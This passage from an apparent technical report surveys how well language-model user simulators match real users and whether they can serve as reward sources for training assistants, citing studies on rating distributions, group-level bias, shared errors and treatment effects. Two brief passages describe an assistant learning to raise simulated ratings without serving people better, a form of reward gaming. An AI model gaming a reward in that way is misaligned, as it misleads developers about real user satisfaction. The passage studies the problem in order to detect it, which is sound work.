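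The ranking of simulators by single answers can reverse when they are judged on the relationships between answers. Fine-tuning gave the closer match on single questions for eight of the ten groups, but instructions matched the pattern of correlations better, scoring 0.16 against 0.09 for fine-tuning. Both scores are far below the 0.999 agreement between random halves of the real respondents, so sampling noise can't explain the shortfall. The model was small and the calculation used group averages, so these figures don't show how well a stronger model would do or whether each simulated person's answers are consistent with one another.

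Correlations, like distances, need a baseline. Among the 85 people in Cummins's study, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, and for one model, changing only the randomness setting moved it from 0.24 to −0.18. But the correlation in one half of the real people typically differed from that in the other half by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations did (0.26). A sample of 85 is therefore too small to show which simulation has the correlation right. Panels large enough to compare average ratings may be too small to compare correlations.

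### Conversational behaviour

Ratings are already numbers, but what users do in a conversation has to become categories before anyone can compare distributions. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, found a way to do this and applied it to 24 simulators. They started from 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, then proceeded as follows:

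1. A language model extracted the user's goal from each conversation, and each simulator held a new conversation with the same goal.
2. A language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, real or simulated: how they made requests, reacted to replies, supplied background and phrased things, and what each message did, such as asking or confirming.
3. Another model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers.
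4. An algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.
5. The researchers compared the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, using Jensen-Shannon divergence and the KL divergence in both directions.

One of the two KL divergences is high when the simulator omits things that real users do, and the other is high when the simulator does things that real users rarely do. The researchers added a small amount to every cluster's share so that an empty cluster would not make a divergence infinite.

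The baseline compares each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. Real users differed from each other by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulators differed from real users by about 0.25 for coding, nine times the baseline, and 0.41 for writing, twenty times the baseline. The writing figure understates the difference, because that simulator's training data overlapped with the test conversations. Larger models weren't reliably better. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat a 70-billion-parameter one.

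The clusters also show what the simulators get wrong. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the simulators closest to human users, reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but it missed terse, businesslike users and produced too many greetings, thanks and compliments. An assistant trained with it would get little practice with terse users.

The clusters seem to capture something real. People shown three descriptions, two from the same cluster, picked out the odd one 87% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The ranking of simulators also barely changed with the number of clusters. A weakness is that the simulated users talked to a different assistant from the one in the real conversations. People may well behave differently with a different assistant, so this could explain some of the gap, although it is unlikely to explain the compliments.

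Mehri and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by choosing at random between two simulators for each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the figure for coding from 0.246 to 0.226, which is still eight times the baseline. Mixing can help only when the simulators have different faults, and many of the 24 simulators behaved much more like one another than like real users.

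## Agreement within groups of users and situations

Suppose an assistant serves two equally large groups of customers. People in the first group are satisfied with 80% of their conversations and people in the second with 40%. A simulated rater that gives 60% for both groups exactly matches the human panel's pooled rate, but it is 20 points too low for the first group and 20 points too high for the second.

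A developer can't tell from these ratings which users the assistant is failing. The simulated figures show the same room for improvement in both groups, but the real room is 20 points in the first group and 60 in the second. The pooled figures also match for only one mix of users. If three quarters of next year's customers belong to the second group, real satisfaction falls to 50% while the simulated figure stays at 60%. The mix of situations can shift during training too.

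A reward source therefore needs a conditional match, which is agreement within each kind of user or situation.

### Customers who lose interest

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) looked for this kind of error among people deciding whether to spend their own money. Chen used 2,790 text conversations between a language model selling a Chinese matchmaking service and parents looking for a partner for their adult child. The parent paid in 793 of them. Nobody had given these parents a goal, so they were free to lose interest.

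The test gave the simulator and the real parent the same conversation so far:

1. Chen stopped a real conversation just before one of the parent's messages, about 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through.
2. A Claude model, with a description of the parent and child, wrote the parent's next message.
3. A language model assigned the real message and the simulated one to a stage: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
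4. The real score, subtracted from the simulated one, gave the bias, which Chen averaged over each conversation.

Chen ran the test on 374 conversations, about half of them with buyers. A second version used 200 conversations, and its instructions allowed the simulator to be uninterested, stall or give curt answers.

| Simulator | Bias for buyers | Bias for non-buyers | Average bias | Difference between the groups |
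|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | +0.09 | +0.40 | +0.24 | 0.30 |
| Told it may lose interest | −0.19 | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.29 |

With ordinary instructions, the simulator made non-buyers seem much keener than they were. Real non-buyers resisted in 25% of their messages and simulated ones in 13.5%, while 22% of real non-buyers and 40% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. Where one parent had written "Busy", the simulator asked how much the service cost. The extra instruction nearly eliminated the average bias, so a developer who checked only the pooled figure would have thought the problem was solved. But it made the simulator more resistant when playing buyers as well as non-buyers, so simulated buyers now seemed too reluctant.

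Chen goes too far in concluding that the ordinary simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly, because the +0.09 is an average of +0.20 early in the conversation, +0.28 in the middle and −0.20 near the end.

Grouping people by what they did later can also make an ideal simulator look biased. Suppose that half of the parents at some point in a conversation will go on to buy, and that their next messages score 3 while the other parents' score 1. Nothing in the conversation so far shows which parents will buy. An ideal simulator would write messages scoring 3 half of the time and 1 half of the time, averaging 2. Its bias would be −1 for buyers and +1 for non-buyers, even though its messages had exactly the right distribution. Parents know their own intentions, but the simulator has only the conversation, so some of the 0.30 would remain however good the simulator was, though the study doesn't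 show how much.

Another of Chen's comparisons avoids this problem by grouping messages according to what the sales assistant had just done, which was visible to both the parent and the simulator. After a sales pitch, 45% of real parents seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. This is the more worrying result for training, because an assistant rewarded for apparent interest would learn to overestimate how well pitching works.

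The study has one author and covers one company's customers, in a setting where parents often refuse indirectly. No person checked the stage labels. When a model from another developer, DeepSeek, labelled 150 conversations, the difference between buyers and non-buyers was slightly larger (0.35), so the difference probably doesn't depend on which model did the labelling. Both models might still mislabel short messages as resistance. The study measures what simulated customers write, and a simulator's ratings could be better or worse than its messages.

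One possible remedy is to give each simulated customer a private level of interest, with realistic proportions of customers at each level, much as the Tencent scenarios supply a hidden intention. Chen suggests using a separate model of willingness to control how cooperative the simulator is, which is a similar idea, but didn't test it.

### Task difficulty, dialect and country

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customers of an online shop. It measured whether the assistant carried out the request correctly, so its results again concern the simulator's messages rather than its ratings. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of 18 tasks, such as exchanging a lamp for the cheapest one available.

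To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each candidate task five times with a simulated customer and sorted the tasks into six levels by success rate (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%). They took three tasks from each level, so the simulated success rate was 50% overall. White Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English had almost the same overall rate, 50.6%. Within the six levels, however, the simulated and human rates differed by 11.7 points on average. Among all the American participants, 31% succeeded on tasks where simulated customers never had, and 39% on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time.

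Part of that gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. Each level has 15 simulated conversations, so if the true success rate is 60%, the standard error is about 13 points. Tasks at the bottom level may also be there by chance, since a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Running the simulator again on the same 18 tasks would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

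The difference between dialects is firmer because it doesn't depend on how the researchers sorted the tasks. Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4% of the time, 11 points less than the Standard American English speakers. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A simulator that produces one success rate for everybody has to be wrong about at least one of these groups. (Race and dialect coincided in this sample, so the study can't separate their effects.)

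For participants aged 18 to 34, the researchers also compared countries and tried two changes to the simulator's instructions. The first change limited polite phrases, which simulated customers used in 39% of their messages and people in 20%. The second gave the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city.

| Group | Success rate with people | Average gap from simulator, in points | Change in gap with less politeness | Change in gap with name and city |
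|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 | −5.0 | not tested |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 | −2.6 | not tested |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 | −6.2 | −7.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 | −4.2 | +8.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Success rates in the three other countries didn't differ significantly from those of the American groups. Neither change to the instructions helped every group, and with so few runs per task, differences of this size could be partly luck. Still, a developer who tested only on Indian users would have added the name and city to the instructions, and made the simulator worse for Kenyans.

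Conversations with real and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer in 62% of those with real customers but only 40% of those with simulated ones. An assistant trained with the simulator would therefore get too little practice with customers who misread their own order or forget half of their request.

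### Exaggerated differences

Telling a simulator whom to play, as a remedy for treating everybody alike, tends to exaggerate the differences between groups in opinion surveys. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four language models answer questions as people with particular demographic characteristics. When the models gave a probability for each answer, their overall distributions for American attitudes were very close to the real ones. But the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers about gender roles, and 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

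A simulated rater with this fault might give 100% for the first group of customers in the opening example and 20% for the second, and the average would still be 60%. An assistant trained on such ratings might learn to treat every member of a group according to the group's stereotype.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also compared the models with a table of the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics, which is a good minimum standard. None of the four models predicted individuals' answers better than the table. On questions about values from 63 countries, every model did much worse.

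The choice of groups can determine whether a problem shows up. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) measures the distance between simulated and real survey answers for 1,392 respondents. The pooled distance was 0.17. Splitting by gender gave 0.16 and 0.20, but splitting by politics gave 0.22 for independents, 0.27 for conservatives and 0.31 for liberals. Smaller groups produce larger distances by chance, but that can't be the whole explanation, because age groups only a little larger than the group of liberals had distances of 0.16 to 0.20. For an assistant, practical groups probably matter more often than demographic ones. Examples are new and experienced users, or requests that the assistant can and can't fulfil.

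### Pushing back when the assistant disagrees

A conditional match can also hold in some situations and fail in others. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) collected real chats in which the user stated a position and the assistant then clearly challenged or endorsed it. As in the sales study, simulators read the same conversation so far and wrote the user's next message. A language model then judged whether each message pushed back, meaning that it disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's position.

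| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 20 |

Luna, the main simulator in the study, pushed back equally often in both situations. Its pushback depended more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed the user's position, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if a language model judged the position correct and 58% if it judged the position incorrect, so Luna was often disputing the opinion it was supposed to hold. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time.

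A simulated user that objects to false claims would discourage the assistant from agreeing with those claims, but its reactions wouldn't predict those of real users. It would also give the assistant little practice at the harder task of keeping to a correct answer when the user dislikes it.

The finding about Luna is uncertain because it depends on which model judges the messages. Huang's main estimate is that Luna's difference is 12 points smaller than real users', with a 95% interval from 8 to 17. On samples of 100 conversations, Luna's difference was also smaller with a second judge model, but 2 points larger with a third. Samples of that size have a standard error of roughly ten points, so they can't confirm or rule out the shortfall. Huang also didn't have people label the messages under the same definition.

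The size of the shortfall also depends on how pushback is defined. After a challenge, Luna claimed in 21% of its messages that the assistant had misunderstood ("I meant ..."), and some of these messages reworded the original position. If half of all the messages claiming a misunderstanding count as pushback, the shortfall is about 5 points, and if they all count, it disappears. The gap between Luna's reactions to correct and incorrect positions remained under every definition Huang tried.

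Showing Luna examples of real users' replies from similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to that of real users, but didn't make it respond differently to challenges than to endorsements. Simulators also don't all err in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers push back less than people when a service conversation goes wrong, whereas four of the five simulators in Huang's study pushed back more than real users.

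### Errors that simulators share

If a developer has no panel ratings for a group and runs several simulators instead, agreement among them makes it unlikely that one has an error of its own, but it can't reveal an error they all share. For example, if three simulators estimate a group's satisfaction at 70, 72 and 74% and the true figure is 52%, they agree closely but are all about 20 points too high.

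Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the overlap was greater between more accurate models. Because models share errors, averaging their answers doesn't help much. For 15 small models estimating unknown quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations between the models' errors of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the measure. Averaging 15 models with independent errors would cut the typical error to 26% of its original size, but with a correlation of 0.64 it falls only to 81%.

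Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, worked out when a shared error matters. Six simulators answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi split each simulator's error on the share choosing an answer into three parts:

error = a + p + m

Here the error a is shared by all the simulators and is the same in every country, the error p is shared by the simulators but varies between countries, and the error m is specific to one simulator. Disagreement between simulators depends only on m. Subtracting one country's figure from another's removes a. If all the simulators overstate satisfaction by 20 points in two groups, they get the difference between the groups right. If they overstate it by 20 points in one group and 5 in the other, the difference is off by 15 points, and the simulators may still agree perfectly.

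Taking a difference has a cost, though, because it combines the varying errors of two countries. Write A for the variance of a and P for the variance of p. When the simulators are averaged, m drops out, and the squared errors are roughly

one country's figure: A + P

difference between two countries: 2P

The difference is therefore more accurate only if A is larger than P. In Zerhoudi's data, A was about 37% of the total error variance and P about 21%, so the mean error was slightly lower for differences (16.6 points) than for single countries (19.9 points). Of the differences that the data could settle either way, 64% were still wrong by more than ten points.

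Disagreement is a better warning sign once the shared constant error is gone. A wrong difference showed more disagreement than an acceptable one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for single countries' figures. But after Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of differences with the most disagreement, 55% of the remaining ones that could be settled were still wrong. Disagreement also misses errors that simulators share. In the sales study, simulators built on Claude and on DeepSeek differed from real parents in nearly the same way, with a gap between non-buyers and buyers of 0.30 for one and 0.33 for the other.

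Zerhoudi's results come from survey answers and may not hold for conversations. In a small additional check on conversations in which people were asked to donate to charity, all the simulators overstated people's engagement, and they again estimated differences more accurately than single figures.

A developer can measure the constant error on some groups and subtract it from the results for others. Zerhoudi estimated it from seven countries, and subtracting it in the other five reduced the mean error from 19.4 to 12.9 points. This correction makes reported satisfaction more accurate but does little for training, where constant errors are harmless. Measuring errors that vary with the user or situation requires panel ratings from each group concerned.

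## Repeating experiments with known human results

Suppose a company randomly gives half of its customers an assistant that apologises before dealing with a complaint, and the other half one that deals with the complaint straight away. The treatment effect, which is the change in average response caused by an experimental condition, is the average rating with the apology minus the average rating without it. The company can then repeat the experiment with simulated customers and check whether the apology changes their ratings by the same amount.

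### How to repeat an experiment

1. Choose an experiment with a trustworthy human result. It should have random assignment and a large sample, and ideally the researchers registered their plan of analysis before collecting any data.
2. Create simulated people who resemble the participants and assign them to the same conditions. Each one gets only the material for its own condition, and the instructions never mention the hypothesis.
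3. Collect ratings with the original questions and scales.
4. Calculate the treatment effect for the real and the simulated people with the same analysis.
5. Compare the sign and size of the two effects, allowing for the uncertainty in each.

If s is the standard deviation of the ratings in a condition and n is the number of people in it, then

standard error of the effect = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Suppose the apology raises real customers' ratings by 0.20 points with a standard error of 0.08, and simulated customers' ratings by 0.50 points with a standard error of 0.05. The simulator gets the direction right but overestimates the effect by 0.30 points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.08² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.094, which gives a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.48. The simulator does worse than a guess of no effect, which would be off by only 0.20 points and is a useful minimum standard for any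 simulator.

Many replication studies instead test whether both effects are statistically significant, meaning that a difference that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the condition did nothing. This is a weaker test because simulated customers cost almost nothing, and with enough of them even a tiny difference becomes significant.

### Why treatment effects matter for training

Because training favours the replies with higher rewards, what the assistant learns depends on how ratings change when the reply changes, which is a treatment effect. Suppose that two possible changes to a reply have these effects:

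| Change to the reply | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise first | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Confirm the order number | +0.30 | +0.25 |

Training on the simulated ratings would favour the apology, although customers care much more about the order number. If the current assistant rarely apologises or mentions the order number, the overall distribution of simulated ratings could match the panel's almost perfectly without revealing this problem.

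Errors that are the same in both conditions cancel out, just as they did in Zerhoudi's differences between countries. Exaggeration is also fairly harmless if it is uniform. A simulator that doubles every effect still ranks the changes correctly. Many training algorithms subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original assistant, and since

2 × reward − penalty = 2 × (reward − ½ × penalty)

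doubling the reward just works like halving the penalty. The developer can undo it by rescaling. No rescaling would fix the table above, where the simulator exaggerates one effect eightfold and slightly understates the other.

### The large replication studies

Most experiments with well-established human results concern surveys, advertisements and public messages rather than chat assistants, so the evidence for simulated raters is plentiful but indirect. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, 2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Across 476 treatment effects, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasts.

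The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), is a little more cautious. It covers 469 effects and describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. It also reports that the simulations systematically overestimated the size of effects. A correlation can't show this, because doubling every predicted effect leaves it unchanged. In a second archive of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many interventions at once), the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The megastudies are arguably the better guide to training, where the simulator has to rank many possible replies to the same message.

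Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with three language models. The models reproduced 73 to 81% of main effects and 46 to 63% of interactions. A main effect is the average effect of a condition, and an interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, as when an apology helps only if the company was at fault. The models consistently produced larger effects than people did, and sometimes produced significant effects where people had shown none.

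*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) repeated 45 marketing studies with more than 19,000 simulated participants played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The simulations reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 27% of the 22 interactions. This is a problem for a reward source because an assistant has to learn when to apologise, and a simulator that gets only the average effect of apologising right would teach it to apologise to everybody.

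A simulator can show inflated effects even when simulated people react no more strongly than real ones. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the responses, and simulated responses tend to vary less than human ones. In the worked example from the comparison of distributions, the panel's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.28 and the simulator's had one of 0.75. If a change to the reply raises both sides' ratings by 0.30 points, the standardized effect is 0.23 for people and 0.40 for the simulator. With 100 raters in each condition, only the simulator's effect is significant. Developers should therefore compare effects in scale points as well.

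How much a simulator exaggerates also depends on the model. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, with or without a credibility label from an AI system. They gave three models the same headlines, labels and descriptions of participants. All three reproduced the direction of the label's effect, but not always its size. After allowing for political affiliation, the label accounted for about 0.3% of the variance in people's ratings and 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, but 17% in a small Llama model's. GPT-5.2 also predicted well which headlines' ratings would change most. Its changes in rating correlated with people's at 0.86 across 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label.

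That is one experiment, and a simple one. In *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models attempted 30 experiments based on classic studies, in many of which simulated participants influence one another over several rounds. Each model did two jobs. It predicted the direction of the effect from a description of the experiment, and it played all of the participants, whose actions then produced an effect. The score is the share of effects in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one:

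| Model | Predicting the result | Simulating the participants |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The other five models showed the same gap. Giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation raised its score only to 0.52, a gain that could be due to chance. Rewording the general instruction to play a participant had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.22 to 0.59.

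Zheng and colleagues argue that small errors in individual behaviour build up as participants react to each other. The simulations were less accurate when more steps separated the condition from the outcome, which supports this. If they are right, a rating of a single reply should be easier to predict than a rating that follows ten turns of conversation. The results also suggest that asking a model which of two replies users would rate higher works better than having it play the user and comparing the scores. Grief-Albert and colleagues' results on estimating survey percentages also support this for post-trained models.

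### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

A developer could skip the experiments and just match the panel's ratings if simulators that give realistic answers also got treatment effects right. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether they do, using an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. A control group received no intervention, and every other participant received one of 11 interventions on climate change, such as a statement of the scientific consensus or the task of writing a letter to a future generation. The three outcomes, each converted to a scale from 0 to 100, were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees the participant earned by doing a tedious task.

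Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) then simulated every participant. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, country, education, household appliances, political views and estimate of how many climate scientists agree, and added the text of the intervention for people who had received one. Li and Ji calculated two errors. The response error is the average distance between a person's real and simulated answers. The effect error is the distance between the real and simulated treatment effects, which they calculated for each country and intervention. They compared the models with two simple regressions, which predict a person's answer from a weighted sum of the same characteristics:

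| Method | Response error, in points | Effect error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

On average, the language models' response error was 1.07 times that of the regressions, but their effect error was 2.10 times as large. The comparison favors the regressions because Li and Ji fitted them separately to human data from each condition, so they used real responses to every intervention and the language models did not. The regressions show how accurate an estimate can be when some human results are available, but they aren't an alternative method for predicting the results of an untested intervention.

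More importantly, the two errors were nearly unrelated. Their rank correlation across countries, models and prompts was 0.10, where 1 would mean that the countries with the most realistic answers always had the most accurate effects too. For GPT-4o-mini, only three countries were among the ten best on both measures. The true correlation is probably above 0.10, because noise hides part of any relationship. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, each country had about 80 people per condition. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of one country's effect is about 4 points.

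Li and Ji tried to improve the prompts, using only the control group to choose among them, as a developer without experimental results would have to. The prompt with the lowest response error showed the model six similar people from the same country and condition, with their real answers. In the full experiment, it increased the effect error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of tree-planting, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt had the model first reason about the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation. It had mixed results on response error but reduced the effect error in eight of nine combinations. Noise can't explain these results, and choosing by response error would have favoured a prompt that made the predicted effects less accurate.

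Some simple algebra shows how this can happen. The error in one simulated answer is roughly

error = b + e

where b is the average error in that condition and e varies from person to person. Averaging over many people removes e, so the error in the treatment effect is the b of the treated group minus the b of the control group. The response error consists mostly of e, because people with similar profiles give very different answers. Suppose b is 2 points in both conditions. The treatment effect is then exactly right. A new prompt might guess individuals better and so reduce e, but leave b at 0 in the control group and 8 in the treated group. The answers could be more realistic on average, yet the effect would be off by 8 points.

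The examples of similar people may have caused such an imbalance, because they came from the simulated person's own condition. The treated and control groups therefore differed in the examples they saw as well as in the intervention.

Li and Ji also found that the models overstated the link between belief and action. In people, belief in climate change and planting trees were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations and 0.75 with the prompt about values, even though that prompt gave the most accurate effects overall. When Li and Ji rewrote three interventions to argue the opposite case, the simulated effects on attitudes mostly moved in the expected direction, but the effects on action showed no consistent pattern. A rater that infers what people will do from what they say could similarly misjudge whether a satisfied customer will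 come back.

Two further climate experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship between realistic answers and accurate treatment effects. These results cover one subject and three lightweight models, and stronger models may do better. But the algebra applies to any model, so a developer who adjusts a simulated rater to match the panel's ratings should then retest its treatment effects.

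### Results in the training data

A model may reproduce a famous experiment's result because the published result was in its training data. Yeykelis and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it knew the papers they were replicating, and it reported no knowledge of them. For five of the papers, they also asked ten simulated people to pick a genuine passage from a set that included three close paraphrases of it. For each of four papers, all ten chose the same wrong passage. For the fifth, three chose correctly, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing.

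This is only mildly reassuring, because a model's report of what it knows is weak evidence, and a model can reproduce a finding without recognising the exact sentences that announced it. Experiments whose results became public after the model's training data ends provide a better test. In the work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, correlations stayed high for such studies, so memorised results can't be the main reason for GPT-4's success. This protection is temporary, because results that were unavailable to GPT-4 may well be in the training data of a model released in 2026.

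A developer of assistants should probably use its own unpublished experiments, because they are absent from public training data and measure reactions to an assistant rather than to an advertisement. If it has none, it can alter a published experiment so that the old result no longer applies, then run the new version with people. This costs more than reusing old results, but even a small set of altered experiments can show that a simulator is repeating people's responses to the original.

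Memorised results may matter less in role-play than in direct prediction. Zheng and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 historical material related to the classic studies before it simulated them, and its score didn't improve.

### A different person in each condition

Random assignment works with people because it gives each condition a similar mix of participants, and the condition can't change who they were beforehand. Simulated people lack this guarantee because the model fills in whatever their description leaves out, and the condition can affect what it fills in. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, describe two health coaches talking to a simulated 30-year-old man. The model may start playing a serious athlete when one coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and someone less active when the other speaks more generally. The experiment would then compare different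 people, even though both began with the same description.

Suppose there are only two kinds of customer, easy-going ones who rate everything 4.5 and demanding ones who rate everything 3. The average rating in a condition is

4.5 × share of easy-going customers + 3 × share of demanding customers

If a technical assistant leads the simulator to play a demanding customer 70% of the time, the assistant's average rating is 3.45. If a chatty assistant leads it to do so 30% of the time, that assistant's average is 4.05. The chatty assistant appears to be 0.6 points better, although no customer of either kind prefers it. Training on these ratings would teach an assistant to write in ways that bring out an easily pleased simulated user, without serving anyone better.

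To detect such drift, Lin and colleagues use negative control outcomes, questions whose answers the condition shouldn't be able to change. For example, a film recommendation can't change a user's race or citizenship. If simulated users answer such questions differently in the two conditions, the model is probably simulating different people in each.

The researchers tried this with six models in three settings. In one, simulated people read one of two opposing statements about immigration before answering a survey question. In the others, they talked to an assistant biased for or against a book or film, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. For most models, the researchers simulated 100 people, 30 times in each condition, and measured the total variation distance between the two sets of answers to the control questions. They found substantial differences across models and settings.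 Two of the smallest and oldest models showed very little drift in the film conversations, perhaps because they are worse at inferring a person from context. More capable simulators could therefore be more prone to this problem.

When answers to a yes-or-no question split evenly, two sets of 30 answers from the same condition differ by an average distance of about 0.10 by chance alone. Running the same condition twice therefore provides a useful baseline.

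The remedy is to settle the missing traits in advance:

1. Run both conditions, then ask the simulated users about traits that might affect the outcome, such as how often they read reviews.
2. For each user, pick one of the answers at random from both conditions together.
3. Add it to that user's description in both conditions and run the experiment again.
4. Repeat until the control questions show little difference.

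This usually reduced the drift, and the estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled. It helped little with GPT-OSS-20B. In the immigration survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models, while adding questions related to the subject reduced it. For a simulated customer, the description should probably specify patience, expertise and how generously the person usually rates, rather than more demographic detail. Stable answers to the control questions still can't rule out drift in traits those questions don't cover.

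### Conditions that make no difference

Journals mostly publish experiments that found an effect. A simulator that reacts to every change will do well on these, so a fair test also needs experiments with null effects, where the change made no appreciable difference to people.

The marketing studies repeated by Yeykelis and colleagues show how much this matters. They counted a significant finding as reproduced if the simulation gave a significant effect in the same direction, and a non-significant one if the simulation also gave no significant effect. Grouped by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the condition did nothing, the results were:

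| p-value in the original study | Findings | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 65 | 54 (83%) |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | 37 | 21 (57%) |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Above 0.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) |

In the last row, simulated people showed a significant effect in 14 of 24 cases where real people had not. The overall replication rate of 68% doesn't show this. A simulator that produced a significant effect in every experiment, always in the published direction where there was one, would score 77% without replicating any of the null results.

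When a simulator will be used as a source of reward, the most informative experiments may be those in which a change has no effect on people's ratings, because they can reveal ways to raise the simulator's ratings without raising people's. For example, the developer might add "Your satisfaction is my priority" to the end of half the replies, confirm that people's ratings stay the same, and check whether the simulator's ratings do too.

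A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect, because the original study may have been too small to detect one. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 and each condition has 100 people, the 95% interval extends about 0.30 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would still be compatible with an effect larger than that of many useful improvements. With 2,000 people per condition, the interval extends only about 0.07 points. The developer should also choose the experiments before running the simulator and report all of them, because otherwise the failures may go unreported.

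### Can simulators handle new situations?

Some researchers think that no set of successful replications can justify using a simulator on a new experiment. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue that language models generalize to text that resembles their training data, which isn't the same as generalizing to situations with a similar meaning. Researchers want simulated participants for new experiments, where a model has the least relevant text to draw on.

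To test this, they took 30 short descriptions of moral and immoral acts from earlier studies and altered a few words in each so that the meaning changed a lot. In "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", for example, they changed "shame" to "shave". They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both. One model was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

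| Who rated the acts | Average change in rating after rewording | Correlation with people, original acts | Correlation with people, altered acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

When the purpose of the beard-cutting changed from shaming to shaving, people's average rating rose from −2.9 to +0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's only moved from −3.9 to −3.8. A developer who had seen only the near-perfect correlations for the original acts would have had no warning of this difference.

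The experiment demonstrates well that matching people on familiar material guarantees little, but it is weaker evidence that language models can't simulate new situations at all. The four models are now old, and missing the difference between "shame" and "shave" looks more like a reading error than a permanent limit. The ratings from the two models that did best also shifted more in response to the changes, and their ratings of the altered acts still correlated moderately with people's.

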